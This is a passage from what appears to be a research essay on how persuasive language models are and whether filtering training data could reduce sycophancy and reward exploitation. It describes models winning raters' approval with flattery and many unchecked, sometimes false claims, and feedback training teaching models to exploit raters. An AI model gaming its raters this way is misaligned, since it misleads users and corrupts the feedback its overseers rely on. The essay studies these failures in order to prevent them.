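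Quiz takers chose an answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9 percent when a person did. Claude's advantage was larger for wrong answers (45.7 against 35.4 percent) than for right ones (88.6 against 85.1). Most people still resisted the wrong answers, and Claude's influence, unlike the human persuaders', faded as the quiz went on.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled this experiment with six others, for a total of 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, but the results varied a great deal between studies. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When the researchers analyzed several features of the studies together, models did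 better relative to people in conversation, though they warn that 12 comparisons are too few for much of an analysis. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average describes models that are now old.

A year later, newer models were more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The first three measured opinions on ten UK policy issues. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told to persuade with information. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with a non-political chat, and how many points further the models moved them.

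| Human persuaders | Their effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was not a significant increase, and the models' effect was still 4.1 points larger.

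The models' advantage came from speed and length. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to about 55 words per message and delayed each one by about 92 seconds, the models' factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models and the debaters were equally persuasive when they could say about as much, which is evidence against the idea that the models understood their listeners better.

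In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. So a model can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the cost is small. But five to ten months after the first three experiments, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was undetectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

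### Whether the skill was already there

None of the models in the 2026 experiments had extra training in persuasion, so instructions and ordinary commercial training were enough to beat experts. The experiments don't show how much of the skill came from pretraining, because commercial training is long and largely secret, and the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that it can matter a lot.

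The reward model results from 2025 are more informative because choosing among a model's replies doesn't change the model. Llama produced every reply it used within a dozen or so attempts, so it could already gain the 2.32 points without further training, although an ordinary reply didn't. But the method can't reveal a skill that Llama lacked, so the result doesn't show that training to persuade can only bring out what a model already has.

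The whole conversations were much rarer than the individual replies. If only one of the 12 replies at each of seven turns had been good enough, Llama without the reward model would have produced such a conversation about once in 36 million attempts. The real rate must be far higher, since several replies would often have done equally well. But a model can be able to produce every reply in a persuasive conversation and still hardly ever produce the whole conversation by itself.

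Llama also depended on the reward model to identify good replies. The reward model learned to do this from tens of thousands of conversations with real people, but it started from GPT-4o, which may already have been good at judging arguments. GPT-4 could forecast the results of survey experiments without such training, so the reward model probably had some of this knowledge before it was trained on the conversations.

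Researchers could separate latent skill from new skill in several ways:

- They could have an untrained model pick the most persuasive of the 12 replies. If its choices worked as well as the trained reward model's, the conversations taught the reward model little.
- They could train reward models on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 conversations. Gains that level off early would suggest that training mostly brings out existing knowledge, and gains that keep growing would suggest that it adds some.
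- They could use reinforcement learning to change the model's weights, then check how probable the original model finds the new replies. Persuasive replies that it would almost never write would be a sign of new skill.
- They could test models saved at different points in pretraining, after the same brief instruction training, to see when persuasive skill appears and whether it grows faster than general writing ability.

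### Changing an opinion and winning a rating

A model that can shift political opinions won't necessarily get higher ratings, because persuading people often requires disagreeing with them, while sycophancy raises ratings by agreeing. Suppose a user rates their agreement that rent control makes housing cheaper at 80 out of 100. One answer gives eight reasons to doubt the claim, and another politely agrees in two sentences. The first answer might lower the user's agreement to 70, a large effect by the standards of these trials, but the user would still believe the claim and may well prefer the second answer.

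The trials also asked the models to persuade people and measured how much each person's opinion changed. In the 2026 opinion experiments, the models had a median of 14 minutes to do this. A rater usually compares two answers to the same question, sometimes in less than two minutes, and the model has no instructions to persuade anyone. The quiz experiment is closer to rating because people had to choose between two answers, one of them wrong, but a persuader was still arguing for a particular choice.

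Some of what makes a model persuasive should also raise its ratings. In a 2026 study, participants rated their partner after each conversation. When the researchers slowed the models down, ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment. People evidently give credit for a large amount of information, even when it is wrong. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

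Feedback training could plausibly teach a model to exploit raters without any special insight into people. If raters reward answers for containing many specific claims and can't check them, training will favor answers with more claims, and some of those claims will be false. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how people felt about a conversation partner, not which answers they chose, so the size of the effect on ratings is unknown.

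Raters also know that they are judging a machine, which may put them on guard. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its success in correcting the misconception by 28 percent. A general awareness that chatbots make mistakes is a much vaguer warning. Quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude as they learned that it was unreliable. Raters have less chance to become wary because they seldom find out which of their judgments were wrong.

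## Removing knowledge of persuasion from training text

To test whether a model's knowledge of persuasion makes its raters easier to exploit, a developer could train a model without that knowledge. Several groups have tried this with other subjects, mostly to keep models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Their method, data filtering, removes text on the subject before pretraining. It works fairly well for specialized facts, but persuasion is much harder to filter.

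### Filtering out specialized facts

In the most thorough public test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. A language model listed key terms from about 24,000 papers on the subject, and the stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a classifier in the final stage to let harmless documents back in. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computation.

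The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each answer separately and so couldn't get clues by comparing the options. Filtering barely affected their general knowledge, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, a shorter account of the work, reports that the stricter filter slightly lowered scores on one broad test.

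Anyone with a copy of a filtered model can try to teach it the missing material. After 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the subject, the filtered models had learned some of it but still scored below the unfiltered model. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred training steps. One of them failed even when the model was trained on ordinary encyclopedia articles, but the same training didn't improve the filtered models' scores at all. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

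Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its other abilities did not drop significantly. The researchers did not publish the share of text they removed, and they left for future work whether the model could relearn the material.

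Their trouble with classifiers may matter more for persuasion. They first tested several classifiers on documents that language models had written for the test, and the most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content. But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining text, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ from the invented ones, and that harm is difficult to define in a prompt. Manipulation is probably harder to define than weapons knowledge.

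### Removing passages and confining knowledge

A document filter removes a whole article because of one paragraph about persuasion, and it misses short passages on the subject in the documents it keeps. Models can learn from such passages, as GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French quotations in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to make models ignorant of it but not of biology. A classifier labeled the medical tokens. In one version, the model read these tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

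Replacing medical tokens with placeholders worked better than letting the model read them. The largest model trained with placeholders, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering out whole documents had the same effect as cutting computation about thirtyfold. Both methods became more effective as the models grew from 61 million parameters upward. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while their knowledge of biology suffered only slightly. They also needed more medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model than a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had suppressed after pretraining. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much, the one that could still read the medical tokens 3 times as much, and the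 one trained on filtered documents 1.5 times as much.

Cloud and colleagues, and later Shilov and colleagues, have worked on an alternative called gradient routing. The model still trains on the unwanted text, but training confines what it learns from that text to one part of the network, which developers can then delete. Rathi and Radford note that this could tolerate imperfect labels, because a model that has begun to store a subject in one place may also store there what it learns from unlabeled text on the subject. This would help because labels for persuasion are bound to be imperfect. Gradient routing could also produce two closely matched models from one training run, one with the removable part and one without it. But it works only if the model can store what it knows about persuasion separately from the rest of what it knows about language, which is doubtful.

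### Why persuasion is harder to remove

Persuasion is harder to filter out of training text than dangerous biology, which has its own vocabulary. Persuasion appears in novels, advertisements, reviews, sermons, legal arguments and conversations between friends, mostly in ordinary words. Often the text doesn't show whether someone is being manipulative. "Only two rooms left at this price" is useful information if true and a pressure tactic if false, so no classifier could label it correctly from the words alone.

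Flattery also needs very little knowledge, since calling a question thoughtful takes no expertise. In this respect it is more like toxicity than virology. Filtering works for biology but has worked poorly for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not a propensity such as toxicity, which doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford offer a compatible explanation. A model trained without medical text can recognize medical words because they are unfamiliar, whereas a model trained on less toxic text has still seen the words used in toxic text in harmless contexts.

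Texts with more specialized knowledge of persuasion, such as sales manuals, guides to running a scam and companies' reports on which headlines won more clicks, would be fairly easy to find and remove. However, removing them might not make a model much less persuasive, because the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials seemed to get their skill largely from general knowledge.

A user's message can also supply information that a filter removed from the training text, much as a passage in the prompt did for O'Brien's models. For example, someone who writes that they have spent a year on a novel and hope it's finally ready has revealed what response would please them.

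Even a filter that worked perfectly would remove useful knowledge. A good teacher anticipates what a student will misunderstand, and a doctor giving bad news needs to know how it will sound. People also ask chatbots whether an email is a scam. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to produce it but also worse at identifying it, so a model that had never read a scam might be worse at warning people about one. In the same study, filtering out low-quality text made the model worse at identifying toxicity and, surprisingly, more likely to produce it, so the effects of filtering out clickbait or advertising are hard to predict.

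A filter also wouldn't stop a model from finding raters' errors by trial and error, as the simulated robot did and as the chatbot did when it learned to target users who liked red.

### How rare the behavior would have to become

The reweighting formula shows roughly how much a filter would have to achieve. In the earlier example of the clumsy poem, praise earns a reward 1 point higher than criticism. If a filter cut the base rate of praise from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the rate after training at β = 4 would be 10 percent instead of 53. That's a large improvement, but more training could undo it. Each tenfold cut in a low base rate raises the β needed to reach any given rate by only about 2.3, so the model would praise half of such poems at a β of 6.2 instead of 3.9.

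A filter could do more if it made praise so rare that training never sampled it. InstructGPT's last training stage used roughly 31,000 prompts. With one answer to each, praise would have to occur in only about one in 45,000 answers to have an even chance of never appearing, so a filter would have to make it about 900 times rarer. In Qu's experiment on combining two skills, a success rate of around one in 21,000 was enough for reinforcement learning to get started.

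The rate of flattery that matters is the one at the start of feedback training, after SFT. By that point, the models that Yang and colleagues studied were already validating users in most replies to requests for advice. Even a very effective pretraining filter could therefore fail if the developer fine-tuned the model on flattering replies. O'Brien's filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of adversarial training, but OLMo 3's SFT uses about 2 billion tokens. Only some of that text is flattering, but flattery is much easier to learn than virology.

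Filtering persuasion text is most likely to work against elaborate manipulation, such as a long argument with one hidden false step. A model might produce such an argument once in 10,000 answers. If filtering made it a hundred times rarer, it would be unlikely to appear during a training stage of InstructGPT's size. This assumes that the tactic depends on specialized text and not on general skill at writing arguments.

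### When unwanted text makes a behavior easier to remove

Some evidence suggests that filtering can backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model with about 1 billion parameters on the same cleaned web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' output on one set of prompts.

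| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering of the model's activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the model trained without it, but was less toxic after every treatment. The reweighting formula doesn't predict this, because if DPO had multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by the same factor in both models, the model that started out more toxic would have stayed more toxic. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can reduce it without changing much else. They found some support for this, in that simple classifiers could identify toxic text more accurately from the activations of the model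 trained on 4chan.

Under steering, toxicity began to rise again when the share of 4chan text went above 10 percent. The models were small, and the researchers suggest that developers find the right share by experiment.

It isn't clear that flattery would behave the same way. OLMo 3 formed a direction for sycophancy very early in pretraining, so a model may represent flattery distinctly without extra examples. Li and colleagues also trained and steered their models against toxicity. A model that represents flattery distinctly may be easy to move toward flattery or away from it, and if raters like flattery, feedback training will move the model toward it.

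Developers can also rewrite unwanted text instead of deleting it. The project *Safety Pretraining* filtered web text, retold unsafe material in a safer context and added examples of refusing harmful requests. For persuasion, a developer might keep a fraudulent email but add an explanation of how it deceives people. The model would learn about the trick and learn to disapprove of it. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their own attempt to replace dangerous biology with false information also failed. Training on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats, perhaps because it taught them enough about the subject to guess well.

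Chen and colleagues at Anthropic propose removing a narrower category of text, about how AI systems might misbehave. This includes research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or game its rewards, and documents that encourage such behavior. They haven't tested this. The research papers have a recognizable vocabulary, so a filter should find them more easily than persuasion in general. A model trained without them might be less likely to reason about exploiting its raters, but it would still have learned that people like praise.

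### Testing a persuasion filter

No published experiment seems to have removed persuasion or manipulation from pretraining text and then measured how easily the model learned to exploit raters. A small version would be affordable because each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the pretraining text for OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 is largely public.

Researchers could train four copies of the same small model:

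- one on all the text
- one without manuals and other explicit instruction in persuasion or manipulation
- one without any passage that a classifier labels manipulative, filtered token by token
- one without an equal amount of randomly chosen text on similar topics

The fourth copy is necessary because removing a large amount of text might weaken a model regardless of topic. All four copies would go through the same SFT on replies that people had checked for flattery. The researchers would then train each copy with the same flawed reward model, which favors flattery and confident mistakes, and count how many sampled answers the copy needed to reach a given rate of flattery and a given rate of confident mistakes.

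If the filtered copies needed many more samples than the fourth copy, knowledge of persuasion would have made exploitation easier. If they needed about as many, general command of language would be enough. The researchers should also check whether the filtered copies had become worse at spotting scams or explaining things, and how much sales text they needed to relearn what the filter had removed.

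A model with 1 billion parameters may be too weak to persuade anyone of much. Rathi and Radford found that even their largest models did poorly on medical questions when trained on general web text, so the researchers had to switch to educational pages. We would therefore learn more from a small experiment about simple flattery than about elaborate manipulation.

### Cheaper remedies

Developers can act later in training without repeating pretraining. Yang and colleagues argue that they should reduce sycophancy by choosing data more carefully throughout the process. SFT is the easiest place to start because its datasets contain at most a few million examples, and a developer can rewrite a flattering reply instead of deleting it. Wei and colleagues have shown that a small amount of well-chosen data reduces agreement with users. However, Yang's base models already commonly accepted users' assumptions,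 and most changed little in this respect during later training, so SFT data may need to teach models to question assumptions as well as leave out flattery. Stages after SFT can also bring sycophancy back, as OLMo 3's final stage did for opinions.

The agreement penalty changes the reward instead of the training text. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty departs as little as possible from ordinary feedback training, so it should preserve most of what raters teach a model. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single penalty for every prompt in which the user is mistaken. That would hold the average rate of agreement steady, though agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling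 by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

Like a pretraining filter, the penalty needs a detector, but detection is easier here. The detector has to recognize agreement with a mistaken user in one reply at a time, whereas a filter has to recognize persuasion in trillions of tokens of every kind of text. Developers can also correct a faulty detector without pretraining the model again. The detector will still make mistakes, since users often only hint at their opinions and a reply can endorse one indirectly. A language model can serve as the detector, but it would have to recognize flattery well, so a developer who had filtered flattery out of one model's training text would probably need an unfiltered model to monitor it.

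Giving raters more time and information reduces their errors, which helps regardless of how a model discovers those errors. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the reading experiment, training improved accuracy once both the model and the reward model had the full passages. Better conditions for human raters aren't very expensive by industry standards. At $20 an hour, judging answers to 33,000 prompts costs $22,000 if each judgment takes two minutes and $110,000 if it takes ten. More time won't help with ordinary users who click thumbs-up because they enjoy flattery, even when they recognize it. The simplest remedy is to give those clicks less weight.
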